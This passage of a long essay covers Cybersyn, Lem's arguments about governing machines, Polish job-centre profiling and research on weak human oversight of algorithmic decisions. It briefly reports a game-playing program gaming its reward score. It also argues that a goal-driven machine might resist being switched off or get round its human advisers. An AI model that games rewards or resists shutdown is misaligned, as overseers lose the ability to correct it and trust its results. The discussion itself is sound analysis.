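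The operations room is the part of Cybersyn most people have seen, in photographs that look like a science fiction film set. Gui Bonsiepe, an industrial designer, and his team built the hexagonal room, ten metres across, in a Santiago building that had housed *Reader's Digest*. People could call up any of 1,200 slides by thumping large buttons in the arms of their chairs, without having to type. But the computer did not drive the warning screens, so somebody had to move the symbols by hand. The room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973, three months late. Beer wrote that "of course it was not 'running the Chilean economy'", and that the team had not yet linked the room to the rest of the system.

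| Part | Purpose | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Carry messages between factories, ministries and Santiago | In use across the country |
| Cyberstride | Detect important changes in factory figures | Working, but probably for only part of state industry |
| CHECO | Simulate the effects of economic policies | Experimental |
| Operations room | Show the results to people making decisions | A finished prototype without its full connections |

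On 8 September 1973 Allende ordered the team to move the room into La Moneda, the presidential palace. They had finished the drawings by the time the armed forces attacked the palace on 11 September. Allende died there that day, and the project ended with his government.

### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers joined them. The truckers carried most of the country's food and fuel, and their leaders hoped to bring Allende down. Beer says money from abroad kept the strike going.

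Flores took charge of the response and used the telex network in a way nobody had planned. He set up an emergency centre beside the main telex room, with separate desks for transport, food and other needs, and similar centres in the regions. Within a day, the centres were handling about 2,000 messages every 24 hours. According to Medina, the messages helped officials find out which trucks were running, which roads were open and who most needed fuel or raw materials.

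Cyberstride had no visible part in this. It was still a temporary program for factory indicators, which did not include blocked roads, and the operations room was unfinished. The government benefited instead from a fast way of sending ordinary written messages and a group of officials authorised to act on them. When the messages threatened to overwhelm the emergency centre, two senior members of the team organised people to sort them, pass on the urgent ones for an immediate decision and combine the rest into a general picture.

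One senior minister said that without these tools the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October. Medina also concludes that the network helped it survive. But the government had also declared a state of emergency and sent in the army, and the strike ended only after Allende brought the head of the army, General Carlos Prats, into the cabinet in November. Nobody can separate the effect of the telexes from the effect of these measures. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that, with few trucks running, better information helped the government waste fewer of them.

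During a second strike, in August 1973, Espejo recorded that between 10 and 30 per cent of the usual trucks were operating, yet the country received its normal supplies of fuel and essential food. Beer explained that transport systems have a lot of slack, such as parked trucks and idle railway wagons, which officials could use once they knew where it was. He added that "normal" supplies were already low before the strike. The network could not protect the drivers, and by mid-August 20 people had died in attacks on the trucks, buses and trains that kept running.

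Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the October 1972 strike. Medina writes that Flores still found Cybersyn useful but no longer thought it could deal with problems as large as inflation, falling copper prices, the loss of foreign credit and the threat of violence. Beer wanted to extend it from production to distribution and consumption. Ashby's law of requisite variety supports Flores's view, because a regulator needs responses as well as information, and learning of a dollar shortage nine months sooner does not provide the missing dollars.

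### Autonomy or control

Beer said he had designed Cybersyn to protect the factories from the government. The computers were in Santiago only because Chile had so few of them, and they were supposed to serve the workers' committees as much as the ministries. An enterprise would receive a summary of the figures from its plants and see a plant's own figures only if a problem there lasted longer than the agreed time. Beer gave the example of a stone crusher in the far north, whose daily output did not concern the Minister of Economics.

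Beer used the black box in almost the opposite way to Lem. Lem feared a regulator that people could not see into, whereas in Cybersyn each factory was the black box. As long as a factory's indicators stayed within the agreed limits, the people above it did not need to know how it kept them there. A factory could even add an indicator of its own without telling anyone what it measured, and the computer would monitor it and report only to that factory. This fits Pickering's view that all of Beer's projects were ways of acting without full knowledge.

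Most of the public first heard of the project from people outside it. On 7 January 1973 the British *Observer* ran a story headlined "Chile run by computer". Beer had planned to announce the system in a lecture in Brighton, England, on 14 February, while the government announced it in Santiago. After the story appeared, he urged ministers to show the operations room on television at once. They worried that the room would then need twenty armed guards, and did nothing. Opposition politicians in Chile described Cybersyn as a new form of surveillance that would increase the government's control.

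Later critics on the right repeated the charge. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) says the system's purpose was to let "powerful men" decide on production, labour and transport using the latest information from factory floors. It also says soldiers found the operations room in the ransacked palace, but according to Medina the room was never moved there.

Critics on the left have objected to how the project began. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) describes a small, ambitious faction in the government that used the confusion after a textile workers' strike in 1971 to plant an "esoteric project" at the centre of economic policy. A German-language Jacobin article (2024) called Cybersyn a masterpiece of branding rather than a workable road to socialism. Beer's own account gives these criticisms some support, since he and a handful of Flores's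 friends drew up the plan in eight days, and the best-known part of the system did the least. But some workers did want Cybersyn, including dockers who later demanded to know why the team had not included them.

Beer partly accepted the charge that the project was technocratic. The research teams were supposed to explain their charts to the workers, get their help and agree on the measures with them. He saw that this did not always happen, and that many of the professionals tended to condescend to workers. Flores chose the professionals for their skills and ignored their politics, partly to avoid accusations of favouritism, while Beer would have preferred people committed to the cause. Beer later said that workers were the best people to model a plant, because they spent their lives in it.

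In April 1973 Beer warned his colleagues in a paper, "On Decybernation", that officials were adopting the parts of the system they liked and ignoring the rest. Used this way, he wrote, the tools "could become instruments of oppression". In July he received messages from Allende's opponents, who considered Cybersyn the government's best project. They planned to keep it after taking power, without what Beer called the "nonsense" about worker participation.

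These messages count against Beer's claim that the design protected autonomy. If the next government could remove the workers and keep the system, the workers' freedom depended on who held power, not on the software. The October strike is further evidence against it, since Flores had needed only a day to turn a network built for factories into one for directing supplies across the country. He had a good reason, but a government could have converted the network just as quickly for a harmful purpose.

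The accusation of central control by computer is also a weak description of what happened. The software probably never monitored most of state industry, and nobody has shown that officials used it to punish a factory. Cybersyn ended too soon for either side to prove much about how it would have worked.

### A dial for the public

In Beer's second project, citizens would regulate the government. He disliked opinion polls because whoever writes the questions decides what people can say. In March 1972 he proposed giving groups of television viewers a dial that they could turn anywhere between total unhappiness and total satisfaction. A needle in the studio would show the combined result during a political broadcast, and everyone would know that the politicians could see it. He left one wall of the operations room blank for such a needle.

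Beer's son Simon, an electronics engineer, built a set of ten dials, and about fifteen friends from the project tried them during a lecture. They soon learned to cheat, for instance by agreeing to swing the needle back and forth to confuse the speaker. The speaker said that lecturers probably stay calm only because they don't know how the audience is reacting. Work on the dials went no further than this trial.

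The Institute of Network Cultures' *Res Publica ex Machina* (2018) criticises this tradition for treating politics as feedback, in which citizens supply information or rate a service but do not argue about what the government should try to do. This objection applies to the dial. If the needle falls while a minister is talking about bread, viewers may think that bread is too expensive or that farmers get too little for their wheat, and a single number can't show which. Factory indicators have a similar limit. Workers can report that a kiln is producing less cement, but not that they would rather see the cement go into houses than barracks.

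### Advice that people could check

Cybersyn had no authority over anyone, and its designers left every decision about production to people, so it was never an electrocracy. It came much closer to what Lem would allow in *Summa Technologiae*, where machines may carry out single tasks and simulate society but humans make the plans and decisions. Beer called the simulator "the government's experimental laboratory".

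People could also understand how the system worked. The statistical method came from a published paper, and anyone with a kiln's past figures could repeat the calculation and see why the alarm had gone off. Ten years earlier Beer had hoped that a pond would regulate a factory without anyone knowing how, but in Chile he chose a regulator that a competent statistician could explain to a minister.

The automatic alert was the nearest thing to machine authority in the design. A program determined when a factory's problem was passed to its superior, and therefore what busy people would notice. Beer also wanted to discard the daily figures once the software had extracted what it needed, to avoid creating a new bureaucracy. This would have made it hard to check later for slow changes that the program had missed. The program would also have sent no alert if a cement works poisoned a river while all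 its indicators stayed normal. Lem's tooth medicine had done its damage in the same way, because nobody was measuring the right thing.

The Chilean experience still only weakly supports Lem's view that people can safely take advice from such machines. The only part of Cybersyn the government relied on in a crisis was the telex network, which carried messages and gave no advice. Ministers never had years of good recommendations from CHECO or Cyberstride, so they had little temptation to stop checking them.

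No known source shows that Lem followed events in Santiago or that Beer read Lem's criticism of his steel mill. Beer's *Cybernetics and Management* was translated into Polish, but *Summa Technologiae* did not come out in English until 2013, eleven years after Beer's death.

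## How Lem and his readers have judged the forecasts, 1964 to 2026

In November 1964 *Twórczość*, Poland's most important literary monthly, made *Summa Technologiae* its book of the month. The reviewer was Leszek Kołakowski, a Warsaw philosopher who had joined the communists at eighteen and had since become one of their critics. He admitted that he could not properly assess the book, but he distrusted its forecasts, and Lem was still arguing with him in 1991.

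### Kołakowski's review

Kołakowski complained that Lem mixed solid information with fantasy so that readers could not tell them apart. Kolwas explains in *Kołakowski i Lem* (2010) that Kołakowski also thought Lem expected technology to solve every real problem and overrated what cybernetics could do. Kołakowski wrote that people in the Poland he knew dreamed of a telephone that could reach the suburbs of Warsaw without cutting out, and of "razor blades that actually shave beards" (quoted in translation by Majewski).

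He called Lem "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning someone convinced that every real human problem has a technical solution. Lem replied in 1965, in a discussion of the book in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*, that he was an ideologist of technology only in the way that a person in a dinghy in the middle of the sea is an ideologist of oars.

Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, calls Kołakowski's charge short-sighted because Lem had warned against giving power to machines, just as he had warned in *Dialogues* against giving it to bureaucrats. Leś is right about the governing machine, because a technocrat would have no reason to refuse power to a machine that knows more than all the economists.

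Kołakowski made a better point about the same chapter, where Lem dismissed religious and metaphysical beliefs as useless for running a society because no observation can test them. Kołakowski pointed out that observation also can't test the aims a black box must start from, such as full employment, or the preferences that make people refuse to hand it power, such as not wanting children with tails. No experiment can show that tails are bad, even if a machine could work out how many a policy will cause.

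Lem's case against the machine therefore rests on the kind of belief he had dismissed, and he could not have made it from science alone. Kołakowski called him a philosopher in spite of himself. Relying on such a belief doesn't refute the case, since any argument about who should rule has to start from some value.

Another philosopher, Wacław Mejbaum, attacked the idea of black boxes in the 1965 discussion. Lem said he was astonished at how radical Mejbaum was, and took the criticism as an almost frontal attack on modern cybernetics.

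### What Lem took back

Lem usually left an old forecast in place and added an essay about it, as he did in 1971 for the second edition of *Dialogues*. Penguin Random House's blurb for the first English translation quotes him on the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" he had felt on discovering cybernetics.

One of the new essays, "Lost Illusions", compares the hopes of 1957 with what engineers had built since, which was computers but not artificial brains. Machines still had great trouble recognising shapes, finding their way around and moving freely, all of which animals do easily. Lem argued that evolution had accomplished this harder task without aiming to. It produced countless variants over hundreds of millions of years, and only those that could survive remained, while engineers nearly always build a machine for one purpose, which makes it narrow.

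In the essay, Lem also warned that a planetary computer network might develop in ways "quite divergent from the civilizational hopes". Majewski calls this the earliest sign of the Internet in Lem's writings. The idea of such a network was no longer very bold, since the American military's ARPANET had begun linking computers in 1969.

The other essay, "Applied Cybernetics", returns to central planning and describes what managers do when they can't fulfil the plan. Suppose three factories are each allotted 40 tonnes of steel, but the mill delivers only 100 tonnes in total. A director with a friend at the mill gets his full 40, and the other two get 30 each. The ministry learns that steel was a sixth short, but not that the director's friendship determined which factories got less. Managers who are officially partners have become rivals, in a competition that is illegal and not part of the plan.

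Lem thought such arrangements pushed the whole economy onto an unpredictable course while the centre lost track of what was happening. He disagreed with people who saw them as a healthy way round obstacles. In the early 1980s he wrote that his diagnosis had proved "terribly true". The diagnosis also strengthens his case against a governing machine, which *Dialogues* had rejected in two paragraphs, because a computer in the capital could calculate a perfect allocation of steel and still not control who got it.

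Lem revised *Summa* more freely. After the first edition, he removed the opening chapter, on art and technology, and expanded others, and he added an afterword, "Twenty Years Later", to the fourth edition of 1984. But he kept his verdict on machine rule. Leś quotes the fourth edition's statement that any form of social equilibrium that uses a governing machine is undesirable.

In 1991 Lem published "Thirty Years Later" in the popular science magazine *Wiedza i Życie*. *Summa* had described "phantomatics", a technology for producing artificial experiences that nobody could tell from reality, and Kołakowski had treated it as a fairy tale. Engineers had since built virtual reality equipment, and Lem declared that he had been right. A writer in Electronic Book Review found his claim convincing. Lem's best evidence was a rule at W-Industries, a British manufacturer, that employees must not drive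 for half an hour after a simulated drive. The rule suggests that a simulation can affect someone's driving afterwards, but not that anyone had mistaken the simulation for reality.

Kołakowski replied that he had never denied that illusions would improve. He had doubted that a user could spend an evening with the young Greta Garbo and notice nothing wrong, and he said people would still have to wait for that. He added that everyone is vain and the art lies in not showing it. In 1996 Lem admitted to "triumphalism". He wrote that his phantomatics was perhaps to virtual reality what a new Mercedes is to a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769.

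The book with this confession, *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* ("The Secret of the Chinese Room"), takes its title from an argument by the American philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for arranging Chinese characters and produces correct sentences he can't understand. Searle concluded that a computer that handles language correctly need not be thinking. Lem rejected the argument, so his view on this question had not changed since 1964.

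Lem's plainest retraction is in *Lem's opinion*, an undated note on his official website, where he wrote, "I was wrong in the assumption that we would soon create artificial intelligence." He died in 2006. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers turned to the methods behind today's systems. His forecast began to come true not long after he withdrew it, though decades later than he had expected.

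The note compares *Summa* to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author doesn't expect every reader to climb every peak. Lem said that he had written about what could happen, and that the book's hero was a "Constructor", a perfectly rational being. He admitted leaving out how people would use biotechnology to satisfy their "penchant for evil". His account of the governing machine has the same gap. *Summa* discusses at length what an honest machine might do to people, but says much less about what the machine's owners might do with it, which was Wiener's main fear.

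Majewski finds bitter complaints about unchangeable human vices in the magazine column Lem wrote in his last years. These complaints are hard to reconcile with Lem's 1964 argument, in which he left decisions to people and assumed that people are rational. But a low opinion of people does little to strengthen the case for government by machine, because the same people would choose the machine's aims.

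### What later readers made of him

Many readers have judged Lem's forecasts more generously than he did. Jarzębski wrote in an afterword to the 2000 edition of *Summa* that the book's ideas had come true to an astonishing degree. Pupils can read on ZPE, the Polish government's website of school materials, that *Dialogues* proved prophetic after thirty years.

The Polish philosophers Polak and Krzanowski, who had already written about Lem's forecasts in 2021, his centenary year, go further in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future* (2022), calling them "astonishingly accurate". They list only successes, crediting him with predicting the Internet, robotics, artificial intelligence and synthetic poetry. They say he did so when the best calculating machines ran on electron tubes, but IBM had been delivering large transistor computers since 1959.

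Majewski is much less impressed. He thinks "Intelectronics", the chapter that contains the governing machine, has aged the worst, because computers developed in a completely different direction. His book first came out in Polish in 2007, when this was easier to believe than it is now.

The critics who wrote about *Summa* in the journal *Science Fiction Studies* in 2013 were less interested in whether Lem had been right. As Leś reports, Paweł Frelik objected that the book leaves out politics, and David Wittenberg thought people read such works to admire them rather than to use them. N. Katherine Hayles, who co-edited the series that included Joanna Zylinska's translation of Lem, argued that his imagination was freer in *The Cyberiad*.

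In *Existential Technologies*, Konior uses *Summa* to question whether people control technology at all. She sees Lem as neither a technophobe nor a naive technocrat. In her reading, people work alongside processes that they only partly understand and whose outcomes they can't foresee, so the problem of the black box extends to all technology. She briefly mentions cryptocracy as leaving too much responsibility to machines, but Lem meant rule by hidden measures, which a ministry can carry out without any machine.

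The science writer Lee Billings misreads Lem more seriously in *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014). He attributes to Lem the paradox that people must yield their agency to far more powerful minds to keep control of their fate. Lem did want such minds to help with science, but he spent three sections of *Summa* arguing against letting one govern.

### The forecasts one by one

Lem's central forecast about regulators, that engineers would build machines without understanding how they work, has come true. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers choose the layout and the training examples, but a computer sets the weights. A large network has hundreds of billions of them, and researchers can so far explain only part of what these weights do.

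Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, reasonably concludes that Lem anticipated deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Majewski's example of a near-black box, the ordinary computer or smartphone, fits Lem's idea less well, because the engineers who design a phone together understand it, and Lem described the technology before black boxes in the same way.

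Lem was wrong about what the machines would be made of. He thought nobody could design the complexity they needed, so he looked for it in living cells, chemical reactions and colloids (fine particles suspended in a liquid). Majewski suggests, in Lem's spirit, that machines may one day outgrow people intellectually, "but these will not be digital computers". Digital computers now outdo most people at programming and much of mathematics. Beer's dish of chemicals was supposed to do an enormous matrix calculation for ten cents. A neural network consists largely of such calculations, and a modern graphics chip can multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, which takes about two trillion operations, in a fraction of a second for much less than ten cents.

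This mistake weakens Lem's argument that the minister could learn nothing useful from the machine. Engineers can copy a digital network, change one fact and run it again, whereas nobody could have restored Beer's pond to an earlier state and tried a different lamp. The minister could find out whether the machine would still have closed the steelworks if coal had been cheaper. The answer would not explain the order, but it might expose a bad one, such as a closure that depended on a misprinted coal price.

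Lem also wrote that engineers could construct a system of any complexity "without any prior designs, calculations, or algorithms". Later in the same chapter he praised the perceptron, an early neural network devised by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In a simple version, a perceptron looks at a picture made of dark points (1) and light points (0). It adds up the weights of the dark points and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. After each answer, a rule changes every weight w:

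new w = old w + (t − y) · x

Here x is the point, y is the machine's output and t is the right answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the perceptron has to recognise the letter A. The rule changes the weights only when the output is wrong. If the output is 0 for an A, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every dark point in that picture. If the output is 1 for a B, the rule subtracts 1 from the weight of every dark point in that picture.

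Lem himself noted that "a relatively simple algorithm" controls this learning. Modern networks use a longer rule, which estimates how much each weight contributed to the error, but people still write the rule and use it to find the weights. The finished network is also an algorithm, a long series of multiplications and additions that anyone with a big enough computer can repeat. Lem was right that nobody would write down the machine's behaviour in advance, but wrong to think this meant the machine could not use algorithms.

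Brown finds the passage on perceptrons astounding for 1964, and Lem deserves credit for it because many researchers at the time preferred to program machines with explicit rules.

Lem predicted that thinking machines would not revolt, because they would have no egoism or desire for power. He thought people who feared a revolt were imagining machines as human beings. He expected the harm to come from a machine that pursued its aim without taking account of its other effects, like his regulator with the tooth-decay medicine. Small cases of this are now common. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding its score. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race.

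The prediction that machines will not revolt is less secure, because a machine needs no egoism to resist its owners. If its aim is to keep unemployment below four per cent, it can't do that while it is off, so an order to switch it off is one more disturbance. Asimov's Machines, as Susan Calvin explains them, protect themselves for much the same reason. Lem's own regulator gets round its advisers without wanting power over anyone. In *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata. Lem już to opisał*, Orliński (2026) discusses the warnings of researchers who think artificial intelligence could kill everyone. These researchers are therefore not necessarily making the mistake that Lem described.

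No country has made a machine its supreme ruler, but this isn't a failed forecast, because Lem offered the supreme regulator as a *reductio ad absurdum*. He came closer to a prediction at the end of "Intelectronics", where he describes a milder version in which the machine only gives advice. People keep the final decision forever, but whenever they reject the advice, they find that it would have served them better. After a few painful lessons, Lem writes, humanity could become "a well-behaved child". He compares this to the cave of Polyphemus, the giant in the *Odyssey* who cries out that "No One" is attacking him, because people obey the machine even though no one has seized power.

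Something like this has happened in chess. Computers have played better than the best humans for about twenty years, and a grandmaster who disagrees with one usually assumes that the computer is right. But a chess player can play out both moves and compare them, while a minister who keeps the steelworks open will never see what would have happened if it had closed. Governments could therefore become as obedient as Lem feared without good evidence that the machine's advice was better.

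### Counting hits after the event

Most of the praise for Lem is weak because his admirers chose the forecasts after they knew what had happened. *Summa* runs to about 600 pages in some editions, and in it Lem says he cares about the structure of a phenomenon, not its probability. Suppose a book makes 200 undated forecasts, each with a one in ten chance of coming true within sixty years. About twenty will come true in that time, enough for an admirer to write an article about, and nobody can say the other 180 have failed, because they may still come true.

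The fiction gives readers even more choice about what to count as a forecast. Orliński observes that much of it was a joke, such as a story about washing machines that become more and more intelligent, but he takes *Golem XIV*, whose machine gives its lectures in about 2026, as a serious forecast. The distinction is reasonable, but a reader who makes it in 2026 already knows that people are worried about artificial intelligence.

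A fairer test is to look at forecasts with dates, of which Lem made a few.

| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automation leaves capitalism without enough paid customers | late 1970s | Did not happen |
| A million scientific journals | 2000 | Tens of thousands in print |
| Science runs short of people and its growth slows | 1994 to 2034 | Still open |

Three dated forecasts are too few to show that Lem was bad at making them, and the one about the number of journals was a side issue. But none of the three came true, while some of his undated forecasts did.

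Lem also deserves less credit for a forecast if other people had already made it. He had learned English by reading Wiener in the 1940s, and *Summa* discusses both Ashby and Beer. The science fiction writer Marek Oramus, however, says in Culture.pl's *Sci-Fi Author Marek Oramus on Stanislaw Lem* that Lem wrote the book with basically no contact with Western materials. Beer had already planned to run a factory with a regulator nobody understood. Lem's own contribution was to imagine one running a society and to work out what might go wrong.

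Lem himself could be careless about who had an idea first. He complained that George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of ideas about machine intelligence, was decent work published thirty years after his own. Leś points out that Dyson was developing an essay Samuel Butler published in 1863, so by the same reasoning Butler was a century ahead of Lem.

*Summa* was not published in English until 2013. Before then, English readers had only fragments, translated by the literary scholar Peter Swirski and the German software developer Frank Prengel. Swirski also included "Thirty Years Later" in a 1997 Lem anthology. Hayles blames Lem for much of the delay, because he answered one proposal by doubting that American translators were up to the job. In 2007 Billings attended the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on machines that would surpass people, and found that very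 few of the people he asked knew the book, or even Lem. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) has ideas about nature and technology close to Lem's, but mentions him only once, for a short story.

Orliński nevertheless writes that one can safely assume Lem inspired the researchers' warnings, since Lem is popular in Silicon Valley and some leading researchers are Polish. A Polish researcher may well have read *Summa* at school, but Orliński quotes nobody who says so. The only influence that is easy to trace is Rosenblatt's on Lem, who took the perceptron from his work. Today's neural networks also descend from that work.

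## Whether human overseers can stop a machine's bad decisions, 2014 to 2026

In Lem's 1964 thought experiment, a human advisory body can stop any measure the machine proposes. Lem expected this safeguard to fail because the advisers would seldom know when to use it. In 2014, the Polish government gave job centre clerks a similar power over a system that was little more than a points table. The clerks hardly ever used that power, even though the table was simple enough to work through on paper.

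### Scoring the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 a new law required Polish job centres to sort everyone who registered as unemployed into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. The centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, could not afford to help everybody. The Ministry of Labour also wanted them to make decisions more uniformly.

The researcher Jędrzej Niklas describes the procedure in *Poland*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. The computer used 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, including age, sex, disability and length of unemployment. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk asked questions that sounded open and then matched each answer to one on a list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 entries. Each item earned 0 to 8 points, Niklas writes in another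 article, for the Berlin research institute HIIG. A government memorandum to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, says the interview was meant to establish how far a person was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter it.

| Profile | Typical members | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Educated people likely to find work soon | 2% | Little, apart from training vouchers or money to start a business |
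| II | People who lack some skills but look promising | 65% | The widest choice, and most of the money |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | 33% | Very little in practice |

The score therefore did most harm when it wrongly put someone in the third profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that this profile shut people out of most programmes. The unemployed had no right of appeal, and the ministry kept the scoring rules secret. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* examines the norms hidden in a tool that officials presented as neutral and purely technical.

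The memorandum to the Sejm states that the clerk who conducts the interview makes the final decision, and the software let the clerk accept or refuse each result. According to early statistics that Niklas cites, clerks refused just under 1 in 100 results. This is nominal oversight, in which a human formally approves a machine's decisions but rarely changes them.

Niklas gives convincing reasons for the low rate of refusal. Most clerks had no time to consider a result in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change, whereas they did not have to explain accepting the computer's answer. The rate could also mean that the scores were good, but this is less convincing because, in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

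Lem expected overseers to fail because they would not understand what the machine was doing. The Polish clerks met unemployed people face to face and often knew things the score left out, but to overrule it they needed ten more minutes and a supervisor who would back them.

The refusal rate does not capture cases where a clerk who disliked the likely result chose a different answer from the list before the computer calculated anything. Niklas found that some offices adjusted results to suit the unemployed person, while in many others the computer effectively decided. The unemployed also learned to adjust their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that collected data from 100 job centres for a 2015 report, obtained the questions and scoring rules after a dispute that went to court. Officials suspected that some people with undeclared jobs aimed for the third profile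 so that the job centre would leave them alone. None of this was oversight, because it left no record and depended on who knew the rules.

Whatever their reasons, the clerks refused too few results to have corrected many mistakes. Suppose the score put one person in ten in the wrong profile. Out of 10,000 people, that would be 1,000 mistakes, and the clerks would change fewer than 100 results. Even if every change was right, more than 900 mistakes would remain.

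Other institutions stopped the system. The Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. The Polish Ombudsman (2016) challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, partly on the grounds that the constitution protects private life and personal data. On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal ruled in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) that the government had breached the constitution, because parliament should have specified in the act which data the tool could use instead of leaving this to a minister. The Tribunal also notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the profiling procedure. Poland abolished profiling in 2019.

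Lem's *Summa* left decisions to society but did not describe a court or an auditor. In this case, a court and an auditor ended the scoring, which the people given the power to intervene had not done. However, they took about five years, and the ruling rested on a narrow ground. Parliament could have kept the scores by writing the same list of data into the act.

### The arithmetic of a rare mistake

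Even a conscientious overseer has a problem if most of the machine's decisions are harmless. In an example with invented numbers, a computer makes 10,000 decisions about benefits, of which 100 are harmful. Bold overseers, who stop anything that looks doubtful, stop 30 per cent of the harmful decisions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Cautious overseers, who wait until they are fairly sure, stop 10 per cent of the harmful decisions and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones.

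| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions stopped | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless decisions stopped | 495 | about 50 |
| All stops | 525 | about 60 |
| Share of stops that are right | 6% | 17% |
| Harmful decisions that get through | 70 | 90 |

The bold overseers are wrong about 94 per cent of the time they intervene, although they misjudge only one harmless decision in twenty. There are 99 harmless decisions for every harmful one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than catches. If p is the share of decisions that are harmful, h the share of those that the overseers catch, and f the share of harmless decisions they stop, then

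share of stops that are right = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

If 1 per cent of decisions are harmful (p), half of the overseers' stops are right only if the share of harmful decisions they stop (h) is 99 times the share of harmless ones they stop (f). Overseers who stop 30 per cent of the harmful decisions would have to stop no more than about three in every thousand harmless ones.

The bold overseers prevent 20 more harmful decisions than the cautious ones but make about 445 more needless stops, so boldness is worthwhile if one harmful decision does more than about 22 times the damage of one needless delay. That may well be true when the decision is to cut off someone's income. But a supervisor sees 525 delayed files, while most of the people spared a harmful decision never find out. An office that judges its clerks by speed will push them towards caution, and may keep pushing until they stop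 almost nothing.

Like Lem's advisers, human overseers could reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at telling harmful decisions from harmless ones. Experimenters have measured how well people can do this.

### What happens when people review a machine's advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a program designed to be fair, and others used a generic program that discriminated.

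Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The participants were not rubber-stamping the advice, since they went against it nearly half the time, but their oversight did not prevent the biased program from discriminating. Gaudeul and colleagues add in the full paper that the fair program reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

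In the invented example, overseers who stop 45 per cent of harmful decisions and 45 per cent of harmless ones make 4,500 stops, of which 45, or 1 per cent, are right. They would do as well by choosing files at random. The comparison is rough, because the experiment compared two programs rather than good and bad individual decisions. Still, it shows that a high refusal rate is no better evidence of effective oversight than a low one, since a ministry could produce a high rate by telling its clerks to reject every third result.

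In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects doctors trained for the task. Each of 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
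|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The table compares good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so part of the drop comes from losing useful help. Even so, very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the machine gave them bad advice. Researchers have found a similar pattern in skin cancer diagnosis. According to Practical Dermatology's *The State of AI in Dermatology*, AI assistance makes clinicians more accurate overall, but wrong advice makes them less accurate, though it influences the most experienced dermatologists least.

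The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked. The article also gives examples of successful oversight: drivers have taken over from self-driving cars in time, child welfare workers have corrected mistaken scores, and millions of people have noticed a chatbot getting its facts wrong.

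In these successful cases, people could check the machine against other information. The driver can see the road, and the social worker may have met the family. A recruiter who follows bad advice, however, never finds out how the rejected applicant would have done, and so learns little from years of practice about when to distrust the program.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Together they tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

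This is a problem for anyone who wants a human to approve a governing machine's orders, because a government would want such a machine for the tasks it does better than people. But an average can hide the most important case. An overseer who makes a hundred decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if he prevents one disaster, as Lem's advisers did when they kept the contraceptive out of the water.

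### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments have mostly responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to be involved. Green (2021), an American researcher on technology policy, examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions without a human, some require that officials be free to overrule the computer, and some call for "meaningful" involvement, for instance through training or explanations. Green argues that the evidence does not show that people can do what these policies require of them.

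He also concludes that requiring oversight makes matters worse if the oversight does not work but everyone believes that it does. An agency can then introduce a program that it could not otherwise have justified, without fixing the program's flaws, because a human is supposed to catch the errors. When an error does get through, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the human.

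The Polish system fits this argument fairly well. The ministry could say that the clerk made the final decision, and the clerk could say that the computer had calculated the profile. Wiener had warned about people who shift responsibility onto a machine. When human oversight is ineffective, they can also shift it from the machine to an overseer with little power.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. If the Polish ministry had needed evidence that clerks could correct the scores, even a short trial would have revealed the problem.

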